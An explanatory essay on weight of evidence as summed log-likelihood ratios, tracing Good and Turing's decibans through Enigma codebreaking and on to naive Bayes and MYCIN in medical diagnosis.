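# Adding up evidence: log-likelihood ratios as belief updates in logistic models

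## Why evidence adds on the log-odds scale

Bayes' rule relates the probability of a hypothesis before some evidence arrives to its probability afterwards. Textbooks usually state it as a multiplication followed by a division. It becomes addition when we express belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the hypothesis is true to the probability that it is false. The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The British statistician I. J. Good popularised the name "weight of evidence" for this added term after working with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers.

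Logistic models have the same additive form, giving the log-odds of an outcome as a constant plus a weighted sum of inputs. They share this form with Bayes' rule whatever their terms mean. In a logistic regression, for example, a coefficient reflects an input's effect with the other inputs held fixed, which may differ from the weight of that input alone. The same problem arises whenever people add up evidence, because a clue's weight by itself may be wrong once other clues have been counted. If two newspapers print the same agency report, the second adds little evidence to the first.

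### Probability, odds and log-odds

If a hypothesis H has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, or logit. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), converts log-odds x, in natural logarithms, back to a probability. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0.

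| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (natural logarithm) | Log-odds (10 × base-10 logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/99 | −4.60 | −20.0 |
| 0.10 | 1/9 | −2.20 | −9.5 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | −1.10 | −4.8 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +1.10 | +4.8 |
| 0.90 | 9 | +2.20 | +9.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | +4.60 | +20.0 |

Equal steps in log-odds change the probability by different amounts. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online introduction, starts from even odds and doubles them five times, which takes the probability from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. Each doubling adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the first adds 17 percentage points to the probability and the last adds about three. Probabilities of 0 and 1 correspond to infinite log-odds, negative and positive, so no finite amount of evidence can bring someone to certainty or move them away from it.

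### Bayes' rule as a sum

Write P(E | H) for the probability of the evidence E if H is true. Bayes' rule for H and for its negation, not-H, reads:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Both lines contain P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* remarks that this is usually the hardest of these quantities to evaluate. Dividing the top line by the bottom one gets rid of it. With O for odds, what remains is

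O(H | E) = O(H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the logarithm of the fraction is the weight of evidence, W(H : E), where the colon means "provided by". Good states the result in his 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence* as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

How much evidence changes the odds on H depends only on the ratio of its probability if H is true to its probability if H is false. Evidence can therefore be very improbable if H is true and still support H, as long as it is even less probable if H is false. Good pointed out that in a court case the two probabilities are often below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and that a juror would find it easier to judge their ratio than either one.

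The base of the logarithm sets the unit, which is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2. Turing used base 10 and named the unit the ban, after Banbury, the town whose printers supplied the stationery for his codebreaking procedure. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, by analogy with the decibel, so a weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One nat is about 4.34 decibans and one bit about 3.01. Good thought that a deciban, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 5/4, was about the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive. He also found the scale convenient because factors of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 are very close to 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans.

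Several people reached this quantity more or less independently. In 1878 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed adding logarithms for independent arguments. According to *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Peirce spoke of weights because they add as weights do on a scale. Good counted Peirce's proposal as a special case of the modern definition. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published the formula for the ratio in 1921 without using the word "odds". Turing worked it out again during the war, for use against naval Enigma, and called the ratio the "factor". When Good told him that it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, Turing said "I suppose so". According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), the name "Bayes factor" comes from Good. He also developed most of the later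 theory.

### A loaded die

Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six one time in three. A six has probability 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so rolling one multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by 2, which adds 3.01 decibans to the log-odds. Any other roll has probability 2/3 if the die is loaded and 5/6 if it is fair, so it multiplies the odds by 4/5, which subtracts 0.97 decibans.

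Suppose five throws give three sixes. The weights sum to 3 × 3.01 − 2 × 0.97 = 7.09 decibans. Multiplying the factors gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 4/5 × 4/5 = 5.12, which is also 7.09 decibans. If one die in ten is loaded, the initial probability is 0.10 and the initial log-odds are −9.54 decibans. Adding the evidence gives final log-odds of −2.45 decibans, a probability of about 0.36. A fair die would average less than one six in five throws, so the run looks suspicious, but the die is still more likely fair than loaded.

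Turing found a check on numbers like these. If a hypothesis is false, the factor in its favour averages exactly 1. For a fair die, the factor in favour of loading averages 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. The average *weight* in favour of the true hypothesis is never negative, but it can be small. If the die is loaded, a throw contributes 1/3 × 3.01 − 2/3 × 0.97, or about 0.36 decibans on average, so it takes around 28 throws to collect ten decibans.

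### When stand-alone weights add

In the die example each throw kept its weight whatever the earlier throws had shown. That will not do as a general assumption. For two pieces of evidence the product rule of probability gives P(E₁ & E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H & E₁), and a matching equation holds for not-H. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms yields the chain rule:

W(H : E₁ & E₂) = W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ | E₁)

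The last term is a conditional weight, the weight of E₂ for someone who has already taken E₁ into account. Conditional weights can always be added, even when pieces of evidence overlap, conflict or duplicate one another. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, recommended making each weight conditional on all the evidence already used. He noted that this prevents double counting, because a piece of evidence used a second time has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a weight of zero. His example of double counting is a juror who holds it against the accused that they are in the dock, when they are there because of evidence that the court is about to hear anyway.

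The rule extends to any number of pieces of evidence. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) uses it to split a classifier's log-odds into contributions from groups of inputs. Each group's contribution depends on the order in which the groups are added, but the total is the same in any order. A clue's conditional weight is therefore defined only relative to a particular set of other clues.

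Conditional weights are often hard to obtain, so people add stand-alone weights instead, each computed as if nothing else were known. This is legitimate if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that knowing E₁ does not change the probability of E₂, whether H is true or false. Otherwise, the sum is wrong unless the dependence happens to change the probability of E₂ by the same factor in both cases.

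Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper that stayed classified for decades, illustrated the condition with a man who may have died of heart failure, using statistics he called "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". One man in five dies of heart failure, so the initial odds are 1/4, or about −6 decibans. The man died in his bed, as do two thirds of heart-failure victims and a quarter of other men, which adds 4.3 decibans. His father died of heart failure, which is true of 2/5 of victims and 1/6 of other men, and this adds 3.8 decibans. His bedroom was on the ground floor, which is true of 1/2 of victims and 1/20 of other men, and this adds 10 decibans. Together the three facts add 18.1 decibans, so the final log-odds are 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. Turing stated the assumption behind this sum, which is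 that the three facts are independent among men who die of heart failure and also among men who do not. This assumption could easily be wrong. If elderly men tend both to sleep downstairs and to die in bed, whatever the cause of death, the two facts overlap and 18.1 is too high.

Adding separate weights is known to overcount evidence that overlaps, but it can also undercount evidence. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and let H be the hypothesis that they match. The fact that the first coin shows heads has zero weight as evidence for H, and so does the fact that the second shows heads. Together the two facts prove H, so their joint weight is infinite, even though their separate weights sum to zero.

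A less obvious failure arises when one hypothesis is vague. The statistician Herman Rubin reminded Good that conditional independence usually requires both H and not-H to be simple, meaning that each assigns a definate probability to every outcome. Suppose the loaded die in the earlier example shows a six either one time in three or two times in three, with equal probability. A first six now has a factor of 3, or 4.77 decibans. It also makes the heavier loading more likely, so a second six has a factor of 10/3, and the pair gives 10 decibans instead of 9.54. By the fifth six in a row, the correct total is 27.2 decibans, while five stand-alone weights sum to only 23.9. The throws are still physically independent, but they are linked because each one carries information about which kind of loaded die this would be.

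### Why this quantity and not another

Good argued that anyone who wants a numerical weight of evidence must use this one. He held that the weight should depend only on P(E | H) and P(E | not-H). In a trial, these are the probabilities of the evidence given guilt and given innocence, and Good could not see what else would be relevant. In particular, the weight should not depend on the initial probability of guilt. He also held that the final probability should depend only on the weight and the initial probability.

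These two demands already relate the weight to the likelihood ratio. Two pieces of evidence with the same weight must take any given initial probability to the same final probability, and by the odds form of Bayes' rule this happens only if their likelihood ratios are equal. If a larger weight also always means a larger final probability, then equal likelihood ratios imply equal weights, and the weight is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. To get the logarithm, Good also required that the weight of E₁ & E₂ be the weight of E₁ plus the weight of E₂ given E₁. Since the likelihood ratios multiply, the function has to turn products into sums, and the only increasing functions that do so are positive multiples of the logarithm, with the multiple setting the unit.

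Heckerman (2013), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*, which dates from the 1980s, reached the same result without assuming addition. He required only that an update and a prior belief together determine the new belief, that two successive updates combine into one, and that logically equivalent descriptions of the evidence give equal updates. Grouping three pieces of evidence as (E₁ & E₂) & E₃ or as E₁ & (E₂ & E₃) must then give the same update, so the rule of combination is associative. A theorem of János Aczél shows that any continuous, increasing and associative rule is ordinary addition on some scale. Additivity therefore follows from weak assumptions, and it cannot by itself single out the likelihood ratio. Heckerman added a requirement he called modularity, which says that if E₂ is conditionally independent of E₁, the update for E₂ should be the same whether or not E₁ has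 already been taken into account. Only the likelihood ratio and increasing functions of it satisfy this requirement.

The distinction matters because the best-known rival measure is also additive. *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence* (2000) described the simple difference, P(H | E) − P(H), as the most standard measure of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. Good granted that successive differences add up, but objected that equal differences can stand for very unequal support. Rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 are both differences of 1/4, but the first only requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 3, while the second requires proof. A rise of 1/4 from 0.9 is impossible, because it would end at 1.15.

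This need not much trouble a defender of the difference. The impossible case shows that no evidence can produce such a rise, and the other two are comparable if "support" means the amount by which belief has shifted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on confirmation gives a theorem that matches each measure to a principle. The difference suits someone who holds that, when H₁ and H₂ are incompatible, evidence supports "H₁ or H₂" more than H₁ alone exactly when it makes H₂ more probable. The ratio P(H | E)/P(H) suits someone who holds that evidence always gives more support to whichever hypothesis made it more likely. The likelihood ratio suits someone who wants modularity. No two of these principles are compatible.

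The principle behind the difference measure is appealing. Suppose evidence raises one suspect's probability of guilt from 0.01 to 0.10 and another's from 0.30 to 0.35. The factor in favour of the first suspect's guilt is 11. The factor in favour of "one of these two did it", which goes from 0.31 to 0.45, is only 1.8, even though the evidence counts against both suspects. Measured by differences, support is 0.09 for the first suspect's guilt and rises to 0.14 for "one of these two did it". Other philosophers prefer a measure that expresses the change as a share of the largest change possible, because it extends logical entailment. Some accept several measures for different purposes, which *Bayes and LP* calls restricted pluralism.

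Updating beliefs, though, requires modularity, and the difference measure does badly on this. A single six from Good's die raises the probability of loading by 0.08 if the initial probability was 0.10, by 0.17 if it was 0.50, and by 0.05 if it was 0.90. Nobody could publish a table of these differences for others to use without knowing their initial probabilities. The weight of evidence is 3.01 decibans in all three cases. The pluralists have a fair case against Good's further claim that his definition captures what "weight of evidence" means in ordinary English, but the arithmetic does not depend on that claim.

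The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised a different worry in his published comments on Good's survey. If two trials each come up 1 half the time, but both come up 1 together only 5% of the time, then seeing the first come up 1 raises the odds of "both are 1" from 1/19 to 1/9, a weight of +3.2 decibans. It also lowers the odds of "the second is 1" from evens to 1/9, a weight of −9.5 decibans. But given the first result, the two hypotheses are equivalent, so the same evidence seems to count both for and against one belief. Good replied that the hypotheses were not equivalent before the result came in and did not start from the same odds. They end at the same odds, as they should, but their weights differ because a weight measures the change from the starting odds.

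### From weight to decision

Seidenfeld also asked what anyone was supposed to do with a weight of evidence. Good's answer was short: add it to the initial log-odds, then combine the final odds with utilities, the values one puts on the possible outcomes. For a choice between acting on H and not acting, the calculation takes two lines. Let *a* be the cost of acting when H is false and *b* the cost of failing to act when H is true, and count correct choices as free. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × *a*, and not acting has an expected cost of p × *b*. Acting is therefore cheaper when p/(1 − p) is greater than *a*/*b*, that is, when

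log-odds of H > log(*a*/*b*).

If a casino loses four times as much by wrongly accusing its supplier as by leaving a loaded die in play, it should accuse the supplier only when the log-odds that the die is loaded exceed 10 × log₁₀ 4, or 6.02 decibans. This is a probability of 0.8. Three sixes in five throws left the log-odds at −2.45, so the casino should wait. Three more sixes in a row would add 9.03 and raise the log-odds to 6.58, above the threshold. The costs affect the threshold but not the weight of evidence, which Good thought should depend on probabilities alone.

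For a single decision of this sort, any score that ranks the evidence in the right order will do, given a suitable cut-off. But the scale matters when we add the score to the initial log-odds to get a probability. If we doubled every weight, we would still rank all possible results of the five throws correctly, but we would put the probability of loading at 0.74 instead of 0.36.

### Scores that lose nothing

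In practice people rarely add the weight of the raw evidence. They boil the evidence down to a score and work with that, and the score may have thrown something away. Good defined the case in which it has not. A score s(E) is sufficient for H if

W(H : s(E)) = W(H : E),

so that learning the score is worth exactly as much as learning everything it came from. (For more than two hypotheses, the equation must hold for every pair.) Good suggested this as a reading of "the whole truth" in a witness's oath, and added that anyone who swears to tell the whole truth has already committed perjury, since approximate sufficiency is the best a court can get.

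For Good's original die, the number of sixes is a sufficient score. Three sixes can fall in five throws in ten different orders, but this factor of ten multiplies both probabilities and cancels, so the likelihood ratio is still 5.12. The cruder score "at least one six" is not sufficient. It has probability 0.868 if the die is loaded and 0.598 if it is fair, which gives a weight of evidence of 1.62 decibans, compared with 7.09 for the full record.

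The weight is a sufficient score. All outcomes with the same likelihood ratio can go into one bin, and the bin then has that ratio too, so W(H : W(H : E)) = W(H : E). *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out that this identity is a theorem when the hypotheses themselves fix the probabilities, but is only a desirable property when the likelihoods come from a model fitted to data. In that case, a reported weight of 10 decibans may really be worth 6. A reported weight is calibrated if the report carries exactly that much evidence. Calibration is a weaker property than sufficiency. For example, a person who hears only that there was at least one six, and reports +1.62 decibans, is perfectly calibrated but has lost most of the evidence.

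Even a sufficient score is only guaranteed to preserve the weight of one piece of evidence taken alone. In the example of the two matching coins, the face of the first coin has weight zero whichever way it lands, so a score that is always zero is sufficient for the hypothesis that the coins match. But someone who kept only that score couldn't tell whether the coins match after seeing the second coin. This can't happen when the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, because the joint weight is then the sum of the two stand-alone weights, and a sufficient score preserves each of them.

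## Adding decibans by hand to break naval Enigma

During the Second World War the German navy enciphered its radio messages on Enigma machines. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many of them with the help of Banburismus, a paper-and-pencil method that Turing had worked out by the beginning of 1940. They used it regularly from the summer of 1941 until September 1943, when faster machines made it unnecessary. The staff added up decibans to judge whether two messages had been enciphered at the same machine settings. Weights worked out for each piece of evidence on its own would often have misled them, because neighbouring letters are not independent and some of the hypotheses covered several cases.

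### Finding the right-hand wheel

An Enigma machine passed each letter through three wheels, which turned as the operator typed, so the substitution changed with every letter. The navy picked its three wheels from a set of eight and could put them in any order, which made 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible wheel orders. The Bombe, the electromechanical machine that searched for the day's settings, took about 20 minutes to test each order. A full search took about 112 hours on one machine or 11 hours on ten, according to *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023). Knowing the right-hand wheel cut the number of orders to 42.

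The right-hand wheel advanced one step for every letter, and when it passed a notch the middle wheel advanced as well. Each of wheels 1 to 5 had its notch at a different letter. Sale explains in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* that Turing meant to use this difference to rule out wheels. If the day's messages showed no turnover of the middle wheel within some stretch of the alphabet, no wheel with a notch in that stretch could be on the right.

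To find such stretches, the codebreakers compared pairs of messages. Each message had a three-letter group, which the operator enciphered to get the message's setting. Every operator on a network enciphered his group from the same starting position that day. Sale's *Bigrams, Trigrams and Naval Enigma* gives the example of the groups RWC and RWL, which differ only in the last letter. Messages with these groups began with the left and middle wheels in the same positions and the right-hand wheels an unknown number of steps apart. The staff punched both messages onto long sheets and slid one over the other, up to 25 places in each direction, giving 50 alignments to try. At the true alignment, the machine had applied the same substitution to both letters in every column.

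Suppose the right-hand wheels had started at A and H. The first message would reach H after seven letters, and from then on the two would be in step unless the middle wheel had moved. Only wheel 2, with its notch at E, would have moved it. A true alignment at seven places therefore rules out wheel 2. The codebreakers did not yet know the actual letters, so they pieced together distances from many pairs of messages. They then used other properties of the machine, such as its never enciphering a letter as itself, to work out where those letters lay in the alphabet.

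### Scoring one alignment

At a true alignment, two ciphertext letters match exactly where the two original letters match. This happens fairly often because some letters are common. If letter *i* makes up a fraction pᵢ of the text, two letters from different places match with probability Σpᵢ², which Turing called the repeat rate. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, notes that William Friedman had already published the idea in 1922 as the index of coincidence. Zabell puts the rate for naval Enigma messages at about 1/17. At a false alignment, the letters match only by chance, with probability 1/26.

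These two rates give the weight of each letter in favour of the alignment:

repeat: 10 × log₁₀[(1/17) / (1/26)] = +1.85 decibans

non-repeat: 10 × log₁₀[(16/17) / (25/26)] = −0.09 decibans

Suppose 200 letters overlap and 16 of them repeat. The repeats add 29.5 decibans and the 184 non-repeats subtract 17.1, which leaves 12.4, a factor of about 17. A true alignment of this length has about 12 repeats on average and a false one about 8, so 16 is a good result.

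The 12.4 decibans still leave this alignment more likely wrong than right. If exactly one of the 50 alignments is right and all are equally likely beforehand, each starts at odds of 1 to 49, or −16.9 decibans. Adding 12.4 brings the log-odds to −4.5 decibans, a probability of 0.26. A true alignment would typically score much lower than this one, since 200 letters add only 4.2 decibans on average and naval Enigma messages were never longer than that.

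The staff did these sums many times a day, so small savings in arithmetic mattered. When Good arrived in May 1941, they were entering scores to a tenth of a deciban. He calculated that rounding to the nearest half-deciban would lose little expected weight of evidence, and suggested they do so. This turned most scores into single digits, and Zabell reports that it halved the time Banburismus took.

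### Runs of repeats

The score of 12.4 treats the 200 letters as independent. Turing described this as a simplified form of the theory, which counts the repeats but ignores their arrangement. He thought the resulting error was likely to be small. But two messages with the same word in the same place produce a run of repeats, which chance alone hardly ever does. His example was two messages with the word "convoy" in overlapping positions.

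To score runs properly, Turing (2015), in *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions*, assumed that once the letters at some point differ, the repeats before that point have no bearing on the repeats after it. We can then cut the comparison into blocks, each ending at a non-repeat, calculate each block's weight separately, and add the weights. Letters within a block aren't independent, so we use the chain rule there, giving each letter a conditional weight based on how many repeats came immediately before it.

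Suppose, using invented rates, that at a true alignment the chance of a repeat is 1/20 after a non-repeat and 1/5 after a repeat. The overall rate is still exactly 1/17, but the blocks now have very different scores.

| Block | Letters treated as independent (decibans) | Runs taken into account (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-repeat following a non-repeat | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| One repeat, then a non-repeat | +1.75 | +0.34 |
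| Two repeats, then a non-repeat | +3.60 | +7.50 |
| Three repeats, then a non-repeat | +5.44 | +14.66 |

A lone repeat adds almost no evidence, while a run of three adds far more than three separate repeats. If all 16 repeats in the earlier example stood alone, the correct total would be −3.4 decibans, which is evidence against the alignment. If they consisted of one run of three, two runs of two and nine single repeats, the total would be +23.7 decibans. The simple count gives 12.4 in both cases. At these rates, a true alignment of 200 letters gains an average of 10.7 decibans with proper scoring, compared with 4.2 with the simple count.

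The codebreakers got the real rates from messages they had already deciphered. Ciphertexts at a true alignment repeat exactly where the original texts do, so any two deciphered messages laid side by side show how often runs of each length occur. Turing imagined writing about fifty messages, N letters in all, around a circle and turning a copy of the circle against it through every position, which compares N(N − 1)/2 pairs of letters. The codebreakers didn't have to make these comparisons, because a three-letter group that occurs *n* times accounts for n(n − 1)/2 of the three-letter repeats. They could instead sort the groups alphabetically on punched-card machines and count them.

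This count includes short repeats that are part of longer ones (a run of seven contains four runs of four). If Mₖ is the number of k-letter repeats counted this way, the number of runs of exactly k letters is Mₖ − 2Mₖ₊₁ + Mₖ₊₂. Turing thought counting repeats of up to seven letters was enough, because an alignment with eight repeats in a row was practically certain to be right.

The result was a short sum of the initial log-odds and a tabulated weight for each run, based on its length, minus a small fixed amount for every letter of overlap. Turing also allowed for separate rates at the beginnings of messages.

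### When to stop

Turing saw that the codebreakers could also use a running total to decide when they had enough evidence. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good describes the rule, which is to accept the hypothesis when the total reaches an upper threshold, reject it when the total falls to a lower one, and otherwise collect more evidence. In Banburismus, that evidence could come from another pair of messages whose groups ended in C and L, because the common starting position kept the distance between those two letters the same all day.

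Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently invented the same kind of test, also during the war. Good says that Turing could estimate in advance how many observations a decision would take, but did not work out the theory of how the total varies before it reaches a threshold. Wald developed that theory much further.

In Wald's version, the thresholds come from the error rates one will tolerate. Every sequence of evidence that ends at an upper threshold where the factor is A is A times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false (ignoring any overshoot), so the total probability of acceptance is also A times as large. Accepting a true hypothesis 90% of the time and a false one 1% of the time therefore requires an A of 90, or 19.5 decibans. The same argument for rejection gives a lower threshold of 0.10/0.99, or −10.0 decibans. With the simple letter scores, reaching a decision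 on a true alignment would take about 790 letters on average, which again shows why runs mattered.

Wald's thresholds apply to the weight of evidence alone. A Bayesian using Turing's method applies them to the log-odds, so an alignment that starts with a 1 in 50 chance of being correct needs 16.9 decibans of evidence to reach even odds.

An analyst adding up log-likelihood ratios can stop as soon as the total looks good without invalidating the result. With conventional significance tests, anyone who keeps collecting data will eventually get a "significant" result against a true null hypothesis, which Good called "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Likelihood ratios avoid this because the decision to stop depends only on evidence already counted. Given that evidence, the decision has the same probability whether the hypothesis is true or false, so it cancels. By the argument used for Wald's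 thresholds, an analyst who continues until the factor for a false hypothesis reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of succeeding. But this holds only if every weight is correct given the evidence before it. A small error repeated at every letter accumulates, and an analyst who continues long enough will reach a threshold because of the error alone.

### How often the evidence misleads

Turing wanted to know whether Banburismus would work before anyone spent months on it, so he calculated the expected weight of evidence and found two general results in the process.

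One is that the factor in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1. The proof takes one line. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible outcomes, all of them possible if H is false. In that case outcome Eᵢ has probability P(Eᵢ | not-H), so the average factor in favour of H is

Σ P(Eᵢ | not-H) × P(Eᵢ | H) / P(Eᵢ | not-H) = Σ P(Eᵢ | H) = 1.

For a single letter at a false alignment, this is 1/26 × 26/17 + 25/26 × 416/425 = 1/17 + 16/17 = 1. Good points out that the theorem is equivalent to what Wald later called the fundamental identity of sequential analysis. Most factors in favour of a false hypothesis are below 1, so a few must be large to bring the average up to 1. There were 49 false alignments for every true one, so the codebreakers had to expect high scores from some of the false ones.

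The sum of many small independent weights has roughly a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose that for a true hypothesis the total weight W, in nats, is normal with mean μ and variance σ². Turing also showed that σ² = 2μ, and that for a false hypothesis W is normal with the same variance and mean −μ.

Good's proof relies on the weight being a sufficient score, so that a total of x is eˣ times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The distribution for a false hypothesis is therefore the normal curve for a true one multiplied by e⁻ˣ. Completing the square turns this into another normal curve with the same variance and mean μ − σ², multiplied by exp(σ²/2 − μ). Probabilities must sum to 1, so this multiplier must equal 1, which makes σ² = 2μ and the mean −μ. Forensic scientists now use the same relation to check whether their scores are calibrated.

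The standard deviation of the total weight of evidence, in decibans, is about three times the square root of its mean. If the expected weight for a true hypothesis is 9 decibans, a factor of 8, the standard deviation is 8.8. The total then falls below zero, favouring the wrong hypothesis, about 15% of the time. It falls below −10 decibans, favouring the wrong hypothesis by a factor of more than ten, about 1.6% of the time. Good found that even when the expected weight is 16 decibans, the total has a one in six chance of being below 4. He later called the result "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics", and remarked that the variance had been disconcertingly large in Banburismus too.

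These cases involve no mistake, because correct weights for true hypotheses are sometimes negative. The formula works well for the simple letter scores. A true alignment of 200 letters has a mean of 4.2 decibans, for which the formula gives a standard deviation of 6.0. Direct calculation gives 6.4 if the letters are treated as independent. The formula is less accurate when a few long runs supply most of the weight, because such totals are far from normally distributed. Good warned that departures from normality can further increase the risk of a false alarm.

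### Hypotheses made up of several cases

So far, every true alignment has had the same repeat rates. But messages came in several kinds, such as weather reports, and a codebreaker might know only how common each kind was. The hypothesis that an alignment is true then covers several cases, H₁, H₂ and so on, and the evidence has a different probability under each.

A theorem that Turing found in a special case, and Good extended, deals with this. Let pᵢ be the probability of case Hᵢ if H is true, and let fᵢ be the factor in favour of Hᵢ as against not-H. Then

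F(H : E) = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …

This follows because P(E | H) is the average of the probabilities P(E | Hᵢ), weighted by the pᵢ, and dividing by P(E | not-H) turns these probabilities into factors. Turing's special case had two parts, one of which makes the evidence exactly as probable as it would be if H were false. If the other part has probability p and factor f, the overall factor is pf + 1 − p, which can never fall below 1 − p. For example, if bad reception garbles one in ten correctly aligned pairs so thoroughly that they look random, no score can count against an alignment by more than 10 decibans.

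The theorem averages factors, while accumulating evidence adds their logarithms, and the order of these steps matters. Suppose that one third of true alignments involve weather reports, and that the first half of an overlap gives a factor of 10 for weather reports and 1 for other messages. The stand-alone factor is 10/3 + 2/3 = 4, or 6.0 decibans. If the second half gives the same factors, adding the stand-alone weights yields 12.0 decibans, a factor of 16. The correct factor for both halves is 100/3 + 2/3 = 34, or 15.3 decibans, so the sum is too low, as it was for the die whose loading was uncertain.

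Adding decibans can also overstate the evidence. Suppose the second half has a factor of 1/10 for weather reports and 1 otherwise. Its stand-alone factor is then 0.7, so adding the two halves' scores gives a factor of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 in favour of the alignment. The correct factor is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, so the two halves together are not evidence for or against it. The remedy is to keep a separate running total for each kind of message and average the factors only at the end.

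The same trouble arises when the *false* hypothesis covers several cases. Turing met it in the Vigenère cipher, where a key letter sets how far the alphabet is shifted in each column of the ciphertext. He first scored key B against "not B", adding a weight for each letter in the column. But "not B" covers 25 other keys, so the letters are not independent if B is wrong. Turing called this a useful approximation. For a more accurate answer, he scored each of the 26 keys separately and divided each key's factor by the sum of all 26.

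The fifty alignments of an Enigma pair need the same treatment, since only one of them can be right. An alignment with 12.4 decibans has a factor of 17.5. If the factors of the other 49 average 1, as they should in the long run by Turing's theorem, its probability is 17.5/(17.5 + 49), or 0.26, as before. If the other 49 all score −3.7 decibans, the mean weight for a false alignment of that length, its probability rises to 0.45. If one of them also scores 12.4 and the rest stay at −3.7, its probability is 0.31.

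## Summing symptoms and test results in medical diagnosis

Turing could tabulate a weight for every run of repeats because only a few lengths mattered, but doctors can't do the same for every combination of symptoms. Twenty yes-or-no findings can occur in more than a million combinations, and no hospital has enough records to count how often each one occurs in patients with appendicitis. The first diagnostic programs therefore weighed each finding separately and added the weights as if the findings were conditionally independent. Statisticians call this method naive Bayes or "Idiot's Bayes".

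### Abdominal pain at Leeds

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at Leeds developed one of the best-known programs, which helped tell appendicitis from other causes of sudden abdominal pain. For each of seven diagnoses, the program started with the diagnosis's frequency among earlier patients. For each of the new patient's symptoms, it multiplied this by the proportion of earlier patients with that diagnosis who had the symptom, then scaled the seven results to sum to 1. For any two diagnoses, this is the same as adding one stand-alone weight per symptom to the initial log-odds.

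The team first tried the program in 1971 on 304 patients, entering what the registrar (a mid-grade hospital doctor) had noted when first seeing each patient. The program's most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

A much larger trial, reported in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), gave less striking figures. It compared 4,075 patients from before the program's arrival with 12,662 from afterwards, across eight centres. The first doctor's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. The program's own top diagnosis was right in 3,911 of 5,739 cases, or 68.2%. Adams and colleagues thought it understandable that the results fell short of the original ones, since junior doctors had replaced registrars. In four of the centres, they also measured the effect of using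 a structured form for recording symptoms without the computer. The form alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and adding the computer raised it to 64.8%. Asking every patient the same questions therefore accounted for more than half of the gain.

Both trials measured accuracy, which depends only on which diagnosis ranks first. Counting every symptom twice would often leave that diagnosis unchanged, so neither trial tested whether the weights added up correctly. Hand and Yu (2001), in *Idiot's Bayes*, examined why a rule whose assumption is typically false can work so well, often better than more sophisticated rules.

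Uneven overlap does more damage because it can reverse the sign of the total. Suppose three symptoms all reflect the same inflammation and each has a weight of +1 nat in favour of appendicitis, while an unrelated finding has a weight of −2. The naive total is +1. If the three symptoms are perfect copies of one another, the correct total is −1, so the program wrongly favours appendicitis. Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, used hospital records of abdominal pain to estimate the probabilities of nine diagnostic groups without the independence assumption.

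### MYCIN's certainty factors

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan's program MYCIN, written at Stanford in the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind an infection from rules such as "if the organism is gram-positive and grows in clumps, it may be *Staphylococcus*". According to *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999), they saw both practical and ideological problems in "Idiot Bayes" and instead asked experts to rate their beliefs on a scale of 1 to 10. Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 (the evidence disproves the hypothesis) and 1 (the evidence proves it). MYCIN combined two positive certainty factors x and y into x + y − xy, so 0.8 and 0.5 made 0.9.

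Shortliffe and Buchanan defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and a negative one as the share of the existing belief that it removes. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, another paper from the 1980s, Heckerman (2013) showed that these definitions make the final probability depend on the order of the evidence. If the probability starts at 0.4, a factor of 0.7 raises it to 0.82, and a factor of −0.5 then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

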